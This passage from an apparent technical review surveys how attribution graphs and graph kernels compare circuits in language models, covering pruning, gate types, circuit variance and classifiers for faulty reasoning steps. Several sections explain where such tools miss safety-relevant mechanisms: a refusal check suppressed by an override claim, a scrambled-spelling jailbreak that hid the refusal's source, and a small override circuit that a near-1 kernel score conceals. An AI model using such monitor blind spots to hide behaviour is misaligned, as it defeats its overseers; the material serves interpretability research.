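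Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back from the output stops when it reaches one. In one representative graph from the 18-layer test model, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the share for the same prompt was 37%.

Errors are worst on unusual inputs, and attacks are often unusual. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model, in scrambled spelling, for password-stealing software. The model refused, but almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

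### Inactive features

Only about 235 of the millions of features in Haiku's transcoder are active at a typical token, so leaving out inactive features keeps the graph manageable. The *Circuit-Tracer* library also does this by default. But a feature can matter because something switched it off, and the graph leaves out those features too.

Haiku has "can't answer" features, which other features suppress when the question concerns a familiar person or has a known answer. If the model invents an answer, something may have suppressed the "can't answer" features when it shouldn't have. The graph then doesn't show those features, because they are inactive.

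This is a serious problem for safety. For example, a safety check might have the activation $\max(0,\ d - s)$, where $d$ responds to danger in the request and $s$ responds to an override, such as a claim that the user is a doctor.

| Prompt | $d$ | $s$ | Check | Check if $s$ is removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous request with an override | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Harmless request | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

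The check is missing from both graphs. The danger feature is active on the first prompt, and it could reveal the override if it also affected the output by another route. If it feeds only the check, however, it has no edge to any node in the graph, and pruning removes it for having no influence. The same is true of $s$. The graphs then look the same whether the check was suppressed or was never relevant.

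Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing pairs of prompts, one about Michael Jordan and one about an invented Michael Batkin, and looking for features active on at least one of the two. This works if the researcher already suspects what is missing. Ameisen and colleagues also suggest searching for inactive features that would become active if one other feature were removed. As the last column of the table shows, this search would expose the suppressed check, though searching millions of inactive features is a lot of work.

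### Linearisation around one prompt

An attribution graph describes the computation near a single input, much as a tangent describes a curve near one point. Consider two units with inputs $a$ and $b$:

$$u = \max(0,\ a + b - 1), \qquad v = \max\Big(0,\ \frac{a+b}{2}\Big)$$

On a prompt where $a = b = 1$, both units output 1. Each edge into $u$ has weight 1 and each edge into $v$ has weight ½. The pruning procedure divides each node's incoming edges by their total, so both units end up with two edges of ½ and their normalised graphs are the same. But $u$ requires both inputs, while $v$ adds them. With only $a$ on, $u$ outputs 0 and $v$ outputs 0.5.

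Keeping the raw weights fixes this example but not the general problem. The transcoder features use a function called JumpReLU, which passes a sum on unchanged if it exceeds the feature's threshold and otherwise gives zero. Suppose two features apply JumpReLU to $(a+b)/2$, with thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7. At $a = b = 1$, they have equal activations and equal raw edges. At $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, the first has an activation of 0.5 and the second has 0. A researcher who knows which features these are can look up their thresholds in the transcoder, but those thresholds aren't available to a kernel that uses only the edges.

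A model might refuse a prompt that contains two warning signs, such as a dangerous topic and a request for instructions. A graph drawn from that prompt doesn't show whether one sign alone would have been enough to cause the refusal.

Ameisen and colleagues measured how quickly the local description becomes inaccurate by making the same change in the original model and in the linearised copy. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. An attribution graph is therefore reasonable to use for forming hypotheses about nearby inputs, but it gives poor support for claims about distant inputs.

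### AND, OR and adder gates

The same ambiguity arises in circuit discovery. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways that several components can feed one node: AND gates, OR gates and adders. They show that the usual search methods miss some of the edges, and that the type of gate determines which ones.

There are two ways to test an edge. *Noising* starts from the normal run and replaces one activation with its value from a run on an altered prompt. *Denoising* starts from the altered run and restores one normal activation. Suppose both inputs to a gate are on in the normal run and off in the altered run, and the researcher changes only $a$:

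| Gate | Normal run | After noising $a$ | Altered run | After denoising $a$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Adder (here, the average) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Noising has no effect on the OR gate because $b$ keeps it on, and denoising has no effect on the AND gate because $b$ is still off. Most discovery methods use noising. A greedy search tests edges one at a time and discards those that don't matter, so it discards the first OR edge it tests and must then keep the other. The edge that survives depends on the order of the search, which is one reason two searches of the same network can return different circuits.

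Chen and colleagues run both noising and denoising and compare the results. Edges that only noising finds belong to AND gates, edges that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and edges that both find belong to adders. They checked this on GPT-2 small with the earlier task of finding the recipient in a sentence about two people. Removing one edge of an OR gate had little effect. Removing two edges of an AND gate did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two edges of an adder did clearly more damage than removing one.

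The combined method also made circuits more repeatable. For circuits of 1,000 edges from a method called EdgePruning, two random starts disagreed on about 90 fewer edges on average, and for a greedy search, on about 22 fewer. The sorting works only if the noising and denoising searches keep about the same number of edges. Otherwise, some adder edges end up in the wrong group.

The combined circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as the noising circuits did, so the standard test of a circuit would not have revealed the missing OR edges. Those edges mostly came from components that do the same job and can substitute for each other. For a kernel to distinguish the gates, a researcher would have to label them by type, since all three otherwise look like two edges into a node.

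### Pruning

Pruning ranks nodes by their influence on the output along all paths. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge, normalise the incoming edges of each node to a total of 1, and put the results in a matrix $A$. The influence of every node on every other is then

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $A$ covers direct edges, $A^2$ covers two-step paths, and so on. By default they keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. They describe these thresholds as arbitrary. One acronym prompt gave the following graphs:

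| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that the graph accounts for, with more weight on influential nodes. All four graphs come from the same run, so graphs are comparable only if the researcher prunes them the same way. Even with equal thresholds, graphs can differ in size. Patel and colleagues used a different model and separate transcoders for each layer, and a threshold of 0.7 left them with about 585 features.

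For most of their work they pruned much harder, to 40–80 features. They tested this on 100 two-step questions like the one about Dallas, and only one pruned graph had no feature for the intermediate step. That is encouraging for large, expected steps, but less relevant to a weak signal that would decide the answer only on some other prompt, because pruning ranks features by their influence on the current prompt.

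### Losses added to suit a kernel

A WL kernel finds very few matches between graphs with exact weights and unique node names, so researchers coarsen the graphs further. *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability* (Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri, 2026) draws one graph for each combination of a task and a way of altering its prompts. In the main version, an edge weight is the correlation, across prompts, between the effects of patching two places in the network. An edge therefore means that the two places matter on the same prompts, which can happen without one feeding the other. Each node keeps only its five strongest outgoing edges. The WL labels record layer, token position, component type and the signs of neighbouring edges, but not the size of the weights.

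In those graphs, layer and position are enough to identify a node, because each node is the entire residual stream at one place. In an attribution graph, many features share a layer and a position, so if nodes are labeled only by these, Dallas → Texas → Austin could look identical to Oakland → California → Sacramento. This doesn't matter to a researcher who wants to know whether the model reasons in two steps, but it does matter if one feature promotes refusal and another with the same label promotes compliance.

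**Bins and signs.** Rounding weights into bins puts the boundaries in arbitrary places. With a boundary at 0.5, weights of 0.49 and 0.51 count as different while 0.51 and 0.99 count as equal. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) applies a WL kernel to graphs of the tokens that features respond to, but labels the nodes by binned frequency instead of by token, so two features that respond to unrelated words can get the same labels. Dropping signs is worse for safety questions, because it gives $\max(0,\ d - s)$ and $\max(0,\ d + s)$ the same edges, even though $s$ switches the check off in the first and helps to switch it on in the second.

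**Token positions.** Many circuit methods add up an edge's scores over all positions in the text. If an edge scores +100 at one position and −90 at another, the total is 10, and the edge looks unimportant. Adding also favours edges with small effects at many positions, since an edge that scores 10 at each of 15 positions outranks one that scores 100 at a single position. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects in GPT-2 small on the task with two people. Ranking edges in a way that prevented cancellation changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, while applying the same ranking method to different samples of the data changed only 3.9%. For the bias towards edges with many small effects, the figures were 17.5% and 3.6%.

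By keeping token positions separate, Haklay and colleagues matched the faithfulness of ordinary circuits with orders of magnitude fewer edges on prompts that ask for a plausible end year for a war. But position 5 may play unrelated roles in different sentences, so they divide each prompt into labelled spans, where "war" and "Black Plague" both count as the subject. They still add scores together within a span, so some may cancel out.

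Averaging a graph over prompts can hide that a model uses different routes on different prompts. Suppose a model uses one route with strength 2 on half the prompts and another with strength 2 on the rest. The average graph shows both routes with strength 1, exactly as it would for a model that always uses both at strength 1. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found something close to this in GPT-2 small. They drew a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that test whether a verb agrees with its subject. The prompts' sentence templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. In one case, they patched a circuit found on one prompt into another to encourage plural verbs, but the model favoured singular ones.

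A feature's name can mislead when it is based on a single prompt. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) describes a feature that appears to detect the word "is" on the Dallas prompt. On other prompts, it responds most strongly to whatever function word comes just before "capital", so it probably promotes "capital" as the next word.

Drawing the graph also involves choosing how to group features under shared names. For the Dallas prompt, Birardi and Paulo's program put 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups, while a human annotator had put 21 features into five. The researchers used each set of groups to steer the model towards answering "Austin" on prompts about the other 49 states. This worked for 40 states with the program's groups and 38 with the human's. Two graphs of the same computation can therefore have different numbers of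 nodes and still be about equally useful for steering.

Even the transcoder's feature numbers don't solve this. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. Larger transcoders had even more specialised features. A kernel that matches features by number may therefore report different mechanisms where a person would see the same step.

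### How much circuits vary between runs

The usual measure of how far two circuits agree is the *Jaccard index*, the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

$$J(E_1, E_2) = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured how much the circuits found vary in GPT-2 small and two versions of Meta's newer Llama-3.2-1B. They used EAP-IG, a fast method that estimates patching effects from gradients. For each task they resampled the prompts 100 times with replacement and searched for a circuit each time. The mean Jaccard index was 0.561, which for two circuits of 100 edges each means about 72 shared edges. The index was 0.790 with freshly generated datasets and 0.799 with paraphrased prompts, though the paraphrasing test left out one of the three tasks.

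Changing the settings can alter the circuit far more than changing the data does. On the task about end years, one setting gave a circuit of 10 edges in the instruction-tuned Llama model and another gave one of 28. The two circuits shared only 3 edges, a Jaccard index of 0.09, yet each disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts. The index fell as low as 0.07 on the task with two people, but that figure deserves less weight because the circuits had at most 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts.

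Some of this variation is real. Méloux and colleagues also computed exact patching effects in GPT-2 small, and the effect of a typical edge varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average size. The gradient estimates varied by more than their average, so the approximation adds noise. When a search keeps only edges above a cut-off, small changes in these scores can add or remove edges.

The index of 0.799 for paraphrases and the nearly separate circuits that Wu and colleagues found for different templates come from different measurements, though they seem to conflict. Méloux and colleagues averaged scores over a whole dataset before choosing edges, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits from single prompts. Averaging can make a circuit look stable by mixing several circuits in steady proportions. The paraphrasing test also left out verb agreement, the task on which the template groups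 separated clearly.

Better scoring removes some of the noise. EAP-IG moves the input from the altered prompt to the normal one in $K$ steps and gives the gradient at each step equal weight. Wu and colleagues weight each gradient by how far the activation actually moved in that step:

$$I_{\text{EAP-IG}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\, \frac{a_K - a_0}{K}, \qquad I_{\text{new}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\, (a_{k+1} - a_k)$$

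Here $a_k$ is the activation at step $k$ and $g_k$ is the gradient of the output measure with respect to it. Across four models and three tasks, circuits found with this method from different prompt samples overlapped at least about as much as those found with EAP-IG, and often more. *Certified Circuits* (2026) aims to guarantee that a circuit's structure stays the same under limited changes to the dataset. Neither approach would make a model use one circuit for every template.

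Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a mean index of 0.8 under resampling as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, well above their own average of 0.561. For comparing two models, the overlap within each model under the same method and settings is more useful than this threshold. If resampled circuits from one model overlap by 0.56 on average, and circuits from two different models overlap by 0.50, most of the apparent difference between the models is resampling variation. A researcher can check a kernel score the same way, by computing it between repeated circuits from one model before using it to compare two.

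## Graph kernels tested on circuits from real models

Few studies have run a graph kernel on circuits from a trained model and checked the result against a known answer. The most thorough is by Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri, who used the patch-effect graphs from the previous section. Edges in these graphs join places where patching has correlated effects. The model was GPT-2 small, and the task was again to work out who receives something in a sentence about two people.

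### Telling two alterations apart

Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri ran the model on prompts altered to break its answer. They restored one activation at a time from the normal run and recorded how much the score of the correct name recovered. They did this for 100 pairs of prompts at 120 combinations of layer and token position in the residual stream.

The researchers altered the prompts in two ways, either replacing a name with an unrelated one or swapping the two names. A classifier then predicted from a graph which alteration had produced it. Each graph used a random 75% of the available prompts. They trained the classifier on 32 graphs per alteration and tested it on 32 more from separate prompts. They repeated the test on DistilGPT-2, a version of the model with half as many layers, and ran it once with 500 prompts per alteration instead of 100.

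| Information given to the classifier | GPT-2 small, 100 prompts | GPT-2 small, 500 prompts | DistilGPT-2, 100 prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List of edges present, with signs | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| WL colour counts | 0.912 | 1.000 | 0.688 |
| Three-node motif counts | 0.760 | 0.995 | 0.672 |
| Eigenvalues and related statistics | 0.500 | 0.912 | 0.552 |
| Vector from a learned graph encoder | 0.609 | – | 0.609 |
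| Raw patching effects, no graph | 1.000 | – | 1.000 |
| Prompt text, no model | 1.000 | – | – |

With 100 prompts, the summaries that record which nodes are connected did best on GPT-2 small. One of these is the edge list, which has an entry for each of the 14,280 possible edges. Motif counts and eigenvalues describe only the shape of the graph, and the eigenvalues did no better than guessing. The learned encoder, a small message-passing network, also did poorly, probably because it had only 64 graphs to train on.

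However, a classifier that used only six numbers describing the prompt text, and nothing from the model, also scored 1.000. The two alterations leave different counts of each name, so the graphs may only reflect a difference visible in the prompts.

Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri removed this shortcut by replacing the first alteration with one that changes the subject of the second sentence, so that both kinds of altered prompt contain the correct name twice and the other name once. The text classifier's score fell to 0.550, close to chance, while the WL colour counts, the edge list and the raw patching effects all scored 1.000.

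This is good evidence that the graphs contain information that those six numbers lack. It is less useful for ranking the summaries, because motif counts and eigenvalues also scored 1.000. The ranking in the table depends heavily on the pair of alterations, since the eigenvalues went from useless to perfect when one alteration changed. The new pair may also be easy to distinguish because of a difference in prompt length. The paper's maps of average patching effects cover 11 token positions for one alteration and 10 for the other, which could shift where the effects appear in the graph.

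A harder test had four classes, so random guessing would score 0.25. Two were the balanced alterations, and the other two were templates with repeated tokens, which the model continues by copying. The edge list scored 0.750, WL 0.708 and the prompt text 0.500. When a task about end years replaced one of the name alterations, the edge list scored 0.729 and WL 0.594, but the prompt text scored 0.763 because the tasks use different words. The raw patching effects scored 0.758 in both versions, and none of the reported graph summaries scored higher.

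In the first version, the edge list scored exactly 0.750 with all three random seeds. A classifier would get that score if it recognised two classes perfectly and couldn't tell the other two apart. If that happened here, the two it confused were most likely the copying templates.

### Why the kernel fell short

The blind spots described earlier can't explain the WL score of 0.912. Layer and position give every node a unique label, so one round of colour refinement separates any two graphs whose edges differ. The colour counts therefore contain all the information in the edge list, which was enough for a perfect score on the same graphs.

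Node colours are more sensitive to noise than edge lists. If a resampled graph swaps one of a node's five outgoing edges for another, most of the node's entries in the edge list stay the same, but its colour changes completely. Suppose each edge has a 90% chance of reappearing, independently of the others. All five reappear with probability $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. For the node's colour to match after a second round, the colours of its five neighbours must also have matched after the first. If each neighbour also has five outgoing edges, the probability falls to about $0.59^6 \approx 0.04$.

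The experiment produced about 18,500 distinct WL colours from graphs of only 120 nodes, so most colours probably occurred in just a few graphs. A classifier can't learn much from a colour that appears only once or twice. More prompts should help, because correlations vary less when estimated from more data. The rise to 1.000 with 500 prompts fits this explanation, although it was a single run.

The results support the same conclusion when the researchers draw the edges from partial correlations, which measure how closely two places' effects are related after accounting for all the other places. WL fell to 0.552 on the original pair of alterations, while the edge list still scored 0.990. On the balanced pair, WL scored 0.917 and the edge list scored 1.000. These graphs are probably noisier, since 100 prompts can't determine the partial correlations among 120 places without extra assumptions.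 WL's score also depends on the classifier. With ordinary correlations on the original pair, the WL counts scored 0.912 with a linear boundary but only 0.615 with a curved one.

An edge based on correlation need not mean that one place influences the other. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri tested this by patching the pairs of places joined by 50 edges from each selection method. Their measure of how strongly the first place changes the activation at the second averaged 0.373 for the most strongly correlated pairs and 0.122 for random pairs, which suggests that many of the edges do connect places where one affects the other. Restoring both places improved the output by an average of only 0.018 more than restoring the second alone. This could mean either that the first place acts through the second or that it has little effect on the output at all.

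This experiment has a more basic limit, which is that all the graphs within each model come from the same frozen network, and the classes are ways of altering a prompt. By the same-weights standard, a method that separates these classes is separating identical mechanisms. A proper test would be to take networks known to produce the same outputs by different algorithms, such as Sun and Toneva's hand-built sorting and counting models, and check whether the kernel groups them by algorithm.

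### Node identity and graph shape

The edge list works because node 17 refers to the same part of the model in every graph. Motif counts don't require nodes to be matched across graphs, which makes them attractive for attribution graphs, where a feature that appears for one prompt is often missing for a similar one.

The usual census sorts every set of three nodes into 16 directed patterns. *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks* (2026) uses counts of all 16 as one way to predict how well recurrent networks perform. Connections in recurrent networks can form loops, whereas edges in an attribution graph always run from earlier to later steps of the computation. Ten of the 16 patterns contain a loop or two nodes that influence each other, so they can't occur in an attribution graph. That leaves these six:

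- no edges
- one edge
- a chain from A to B to C
- one source with two targets
- two sources with one target
- the feedforward loop, in which A influences C both directly and through B

Feedforward loops are common in attribution graphs. Lindsey and colleagues noted that one node often influences another along several paths of different lengths. The residual stream allows this because a feature that affects a later one through an intermediate layer can usually also affect it directly. Motif profiles for arithmetic, factual recall and refusal are therefore likely to look similar. A profile might reveal an unusually dense or shallow graph, but it can't show whether a feedforward loop ends at a feature for refusing or one for complying.

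Coarse labels restore some of the missing information about what each node represents. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) builds attribution graphs for models that answer questions from retrieved documents. It combines three-node motif ratios, density and the longest path with a label for each node's role, such as question, context or answer. Unlike motif counts alone, these labels can distinguish influence that starts in the documents from influence that starts in the question.

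*From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* shows how little a kernel may add when its labels are too coarse. The study compared features from a *sparse autoencoder*, which resembles a transcoder but learns to reconstruct a layer's activations instead of copying its input-output behaviour. The researchers built a graph for each of 2,048 features of GPT-2 small, with edges joining tokens that often occur together near the feature's strong activations. They sorted the features into ten clusters with a WL-style kernel and measured purity, the share of features whose type matches the majority type in their cluster. The main types were symbolic (mostly punctuation and digits) and alphabetic.

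| Basis for clustering | Purity |
| --- | --- |
| Token counts, no graph | 0.854 |
| WL-style kernel | 0.760 |
| Features' output vectors | 0.754 |

Clustering by token counts scored much higher than clustering by the kernel. Clustering by output vectors produced no cluster with an alphabetic majority, and its score of 0.754 appears to be the share of symbolic features in the sample. If so, putting all 2,048 features into one cluster would give the same score, and the kernel scored 0.006 higher than no clustering.

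The kernel did find one mostly alphabetic cluster, though only 52% of its 161 features were alphabetic. The cluster disappeared when the researchers removed the edges, so it depended on them. But when they shuffled the node labels, overall purity rose slightly, from 0.757 to 0.768 (averaged over ten runs of the clustering). The labels, which were binned token frequencies, therefore seem to have contributed very little to the clustering.

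### Whether the wiring adds information

Stronger evidence that wiring helps comes from work on finding circuits, which is a different task from comparing them. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) trained a message-passing network to predict which edges of a model's computation graph belong to the circuit for a task.

Training and testing such a network requires models whose circuits are known. Tan and colleagues used InterpBench, a collection of small transformers trained to follow given programs step by step, so that each program determines the correct circuit. They added eight models of their own and, after removing near-duplicates, trained on 25 cases and tested on 16 others. They kept related cases together in either the training set or the test set. Two cases counted as related if, for example, their circuits were isomorphic and the matched components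 had the same roles.

Their reason for using a graph is that connections interact. Let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be the changes in the task score when a researcher patches each of two connections alone, and $\delta_{12}$ the change when the researcher patches both. The interaction is the part of the joint effect that the separate effects don't explain:

$$I_{12} = \delta_{12} - (\delta_1 + \delta_2)$$

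The gates from the previous section show what this measures. Start with both inputs on and switch them off:

| Gate | Switch off $a$ | Switch off $b$ | Switch off both | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adder (average) | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| AND | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Suppose two connections feed the same input of a component at the same token position, and patching them changes the signals they carry by $\Delta m_1$ and $\Delta m_2$. Tan and colleagues prove that, for small changes,

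$$I_{12} \approx \Delta m_1^{\top}\, Q\, \Delta m_2$$

where $Q$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the task score with respect to the component's input. The error shrinks with the cube of the size of the changes. For example, let the input be $(a, b)$ and the score be the product $ab$. Then $Q$ has zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere. Starting from $a = b = 1$, switching off the inputs gives $\Delta m_1 = (-1, 0)$ and $\Delta m_2 = (0, -1)$, and the formula gives 1, the same as for the AND gate. (It happens to be exact here, even though the changes aren't small.)

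The proof requires a smooth score, so it doesn't apply at the kink of a ReLU, but the definition of the interaction still applies there. A list of separate edge scores can't represent the interaction, because the interaction belongs to a pair of edges. A message-passing network can carry information about one edge to the other through the component they share.

On the 16 test cases, the median *AUROC* was 0.946 with message passing and 0.926 without it. AUROC is roughly the probability that a randomly chosen circuit edge ranks above a randomly chosen edge outside the circuit, so guessing scores 0.5. The version without message passing still received activations and gradients for each edge, so most of the performance came from information about individual edges. The gain of 0.020 from message passing is not much larger than the variation in each median between random starts, which is about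 0.014.

AUROC can be high even when the top-ranked edges include many mistakes, because only about 6% of edges belong to the circuit in the median case. Tan and colleagues also limited each method to as many edges as the true circuit has. Message passing then made a bigger difference:

| Measure (median over the test cases) | With message passing | Without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC from ten cut-offs | 0.946 | 0.926 |
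| AUROC from every possible cut-off | 0.945 | 0.858 |
| Share of selected edges that are correct | 0.534 | 0.381 |
| Share of the true circuit found | 0.462 | 0.300 |

The second row uses a different design, which the researchers selected separately for that measure.

Some of the benefit may come from letting edges exchange information, regardless of the wiring. In further experiments, Tan and colleagues connected every component to every other one. For one design, the median AUROC was 0.905 with no connections, 0.944 with the real ones and 0.940 with all possible ones, so connecting everything helped almost as much as the real wiring. For another design, the figures were 0.936, 0.962 and 0.937, so only the real wiring helped noticeably.

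The trained network did not outperform methods that analyse each model separately. EAP-IG, the gradient method from the previous section, had a higher median AUROC. ACDC, a greedy search, got 71% of its selected edges right when limited to the size of the true circuit. The test models are tiny, with at most 1,520 edges in their computation graphs. The experiment supports using the wiring together with information about each edge, but it doesn't show that a message-passing network could recognise the same algorithm in two large models.

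### CLIP circuits across image styles

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, used a WL kernel to investigate why a model fails. CLIP models learn to match images with captions. The researchers trained CLIP models on photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and quick doodles, leaving some kinds of object out of one style. They then tested whether the models recognised those objects in that style.

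When one model had seen doodles of an object in training, it recognised 46.2% of new doodles of that object. For objects it had seen only in other styles, it recognised 0.7% of doodles. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model processed doodles with largely separate circuitry, which would prevent it from using what it had learned from other styles.

To test this, they drew a circuit for each object in each style, keeping the most important 10% of neurons in each layer and the three strongest inputs to each neuron. They then compared the circuits for the same object across styles using a normalised WL kernel with three rounds. Doodle circuits had an average similarity of 0.218 to those of other styles, compared with an average of 0.268 for the remaining styles.

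The results for each style make the doodles look less exceptional. Infographics scored 0.246, paintings 0.266, photographs and sketches 0.273, and clip art 0.281, so infographics are closer to doodles than to clip art. This may still fit the explanation, because in the main experiments the comparable models recognised only 12.7% of unseen objects in infographics, the lowest figure after doodles. But infographics are hard anyway, since even models trained on infographics of those objects reached only 18.8%.

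Doodles also had the smallest share of important neurons in common with other styles. The kernel agrees with this simpler measure, which ignores edges, so it's unclear how much the wiring adds. To judge whether a gap of 0.050 is large, a researcher would need the kernel score for two circuits from different images of the same object in the same style.

### How a score near 1 can hide a difference

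A high kernel score can be as hard to interpret as a small gap between low scores. If a graph of 1,000 uniquely named nodes gains five new nodes that connect to ten of the originals, the score between the old and new graphs could stay high, even though the five new nodes might be a small circuit that overrides a refusal.

In round 0, all 1,000 old names match. In round 1, the ten old nodes with new neighbours change colour, so 990 colours match. Each colour occurs only once in a graph, so the normalised WL kernel over these two rounds is

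$$\bar{k} = \frac{1000 + 990}{\sqrt{(1000 + 1000)(1005 + 1005)}} \approx 0.993$$

More generally, adding $m$ nodes that touch $t$ of the $n$ old ones lowers the score by about $(m + t)/2n$ when $m$ and $t$ are small compared with $n$. The drop depends on how much of the graph changes, not on what the change does. In a graph of 10,000 nodes, the same addition would give a score of about 0.999.

Suppose instead that nobody adds a circuit, but a new sample of prompts removes 50 weak edges that share no nodes. All the names still match, but the 100 nodes at the ends of these edges change colour in round 1, so the score is $(1000 + 900)/2000 = 0.95$. This harmless variation lowers the score more than the added circuit did, so any threshold that accepts the variation also accepts the circuit.

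Running more rounds doesn't solve this, because the effects of noise spread too. If each of the ten touched nodes has 20 other neighbours, all different, another 200 colours change in round 2 and the score falls from 0.993 to 0.924. But if every node has about 20 neighbours, chosen at random, noise that removes 50 edges leaves only about 11% of colours unchanged after round 2, and the score for the noisy graph falls from 0.95 to about 0.67.

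The difference is still present in the colours, but adding them up into one number hides it. Because the nodes have unique names, a program can list the colours that don't match. In this example, the list covers the five new nodes and the ten they connect to, which a researcher could examine by hand. If resampling changes another 100 nodes, the list is longer, but repeated samples should help separate persistent changes from random ones. A trained classifier can also give extra weight to the few colours that matter, provided its training examples include that kind of change.

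### Controls for a fair comparison

The experiments above suggest four controls for any claim that a graph method recognises mechanisms.

A classifier that reads only the prompts should do badly. Matching the number of names, as Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri did, removes one shortcut, but six hand-picked numbers can miss other shortcuts. A stricter control would train a text classifier on the full prompts and also match their length and vocabulary. When the compared graphs come from two models, both can receive the same prompts.

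Researchers should also test the same classifier on the measurements they used to draw the graph. In the original test on GPT-2 small, 120 raw patching effects were enough for a perfect score, and a list of the most important nodes, without edges, scored 0.992. A graph may be easier to inspect than the raw numbers, but if it doesn't improve classification, the result isn't evidence that the wiring matters.

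**Shuffled edges.** If a method depends on which nodes are connected, shuffling the edges at random should lower its score. In the original test, shuffling the edges lowered accuracy with a weighted edge list from 0.969 to 0.505, and shuffling only the weights lowered it almost as much, to 0.519. In the first four-class test, however, shuffling the edges reduced accuracy to 0.257, about the same as guessing, while shuffling only the weights left it at 0.549, so the edges were informative even without the correct weights. A good shuffle preserves the number of edges each node has. Otherwise, the score may fall because the shuffle changed which nodes are highly connected, even if the method ignores which nodes are connected to each other.

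**Resampling noise.** As with circuit overlap, the baseline for a kernel score between two mechanisms should be the score between repeated graphs of one mechanism. The repeats should include new prompts, new templates and, where possible, new training runs, because each can change a circuit differently. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measures how consistent language model circuits are within a task and how specific they are to that task.

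Resampled graphs also make a test look larger than it is, because 32 graphs drawn from one set of prompts are not 32 independent examples of a mechanism. A classifier that recognises them may have learned the peculiarities of that set. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri partly avoided this problem by testing on separate prompts. Tan and colleagues went further and tested on programs unrelated to any in the training data. An equivalent test for comparing mechanisms would train a classifier on some pairs of networks with known algorithms, then test it on networks and tasks that were not in the training data.

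## Telling faulty and unsafe runs from sound ones

Most of the classifiers in the previous section had to identify the kind of prompt behind a graph. For people who rely on a language model, a more practical question is whether the run that produced an answer went wrong. Several groups have drawn attribution graphs for good and bad runs of the same model and looked for a measure that separates them. The weights are identical in every run, so any difference comes from which parts of the model were active and how they influenced one another.

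### Wrong steps in written reasoning

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) asked Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to solve problems step by step. They then tried to predict from an attribution graph whether each written step was correct.

They replaced each MLP layer with a transcoder of 131,072 features, of which at most 128 are active at a time. For each step, they built the graph at the last token, pruned it and reduced it to a fixed list of numbers. They then trained a classifier made of many small decision trees on labelled steps.

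The problems were Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and school maths problems. For the first two, a larger language model and a program each judged every step, and the researchers kept only the steps on which the two agreed. For school maths, they relied on the language model alone. They also discarded everything after the first wrong step, because a later step can follow validly from a wrong number.

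The scores below are AUROCs multiplied by 100, so guessing scores 50. The last column shows how many correct steps the classifier flags when it is set to catch 95% of the wrong ones.

| Task | Share of steps that are wrong | Best baseline | Graph classifier | Correct steps flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boolean | 0.2% | 58.81 | 75.87 | 79.17% |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 76.45 | 92.47 | 37.09% |
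| School maths | 6.6% | 62.55 | 70.17 | 79.61% |

The classifier is impressive at ranking arithmetic steps by how likely they are to be wrong, but it would be a poor way to flag errors in practice. Out of 10,000 arithmetic steps, about 120 are wrong. The classifier would catch 114 of them but also flag about 3,660 correct steps, so only about 3% of the steps it flags would be wrong. Zhao and colleagues present the method as a research tool and consider it to take too much computation for routine checking.

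The best baseline in each row uses only the model's output scores. The researchers also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations directly, but these scored only about 54 on arithmetic. For Boolean expressions and school maths, the linear probe worked best on layer 0, the token embeddings averaged over the step, where it scored 52.91 and 55.86. These embeddings contain little more than which words are in the step, so the result is a useful control. It suggests that wording reveals very little about whether a step is faulty. But a comparison with probes this weak can't establish that graphs are better than activations in general.

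Much of the signal is present before the model writes the step. When the researchers built the graph at the end of the previous step, the arithmetic score was still 85.95, and the school maths score hardly changed. The classifier may therefore be detecting difficult situations as well as errors. Problem size can't explain all of the signal, because the graph classifier kept its lead among arithmetic problems with the same number of operators.

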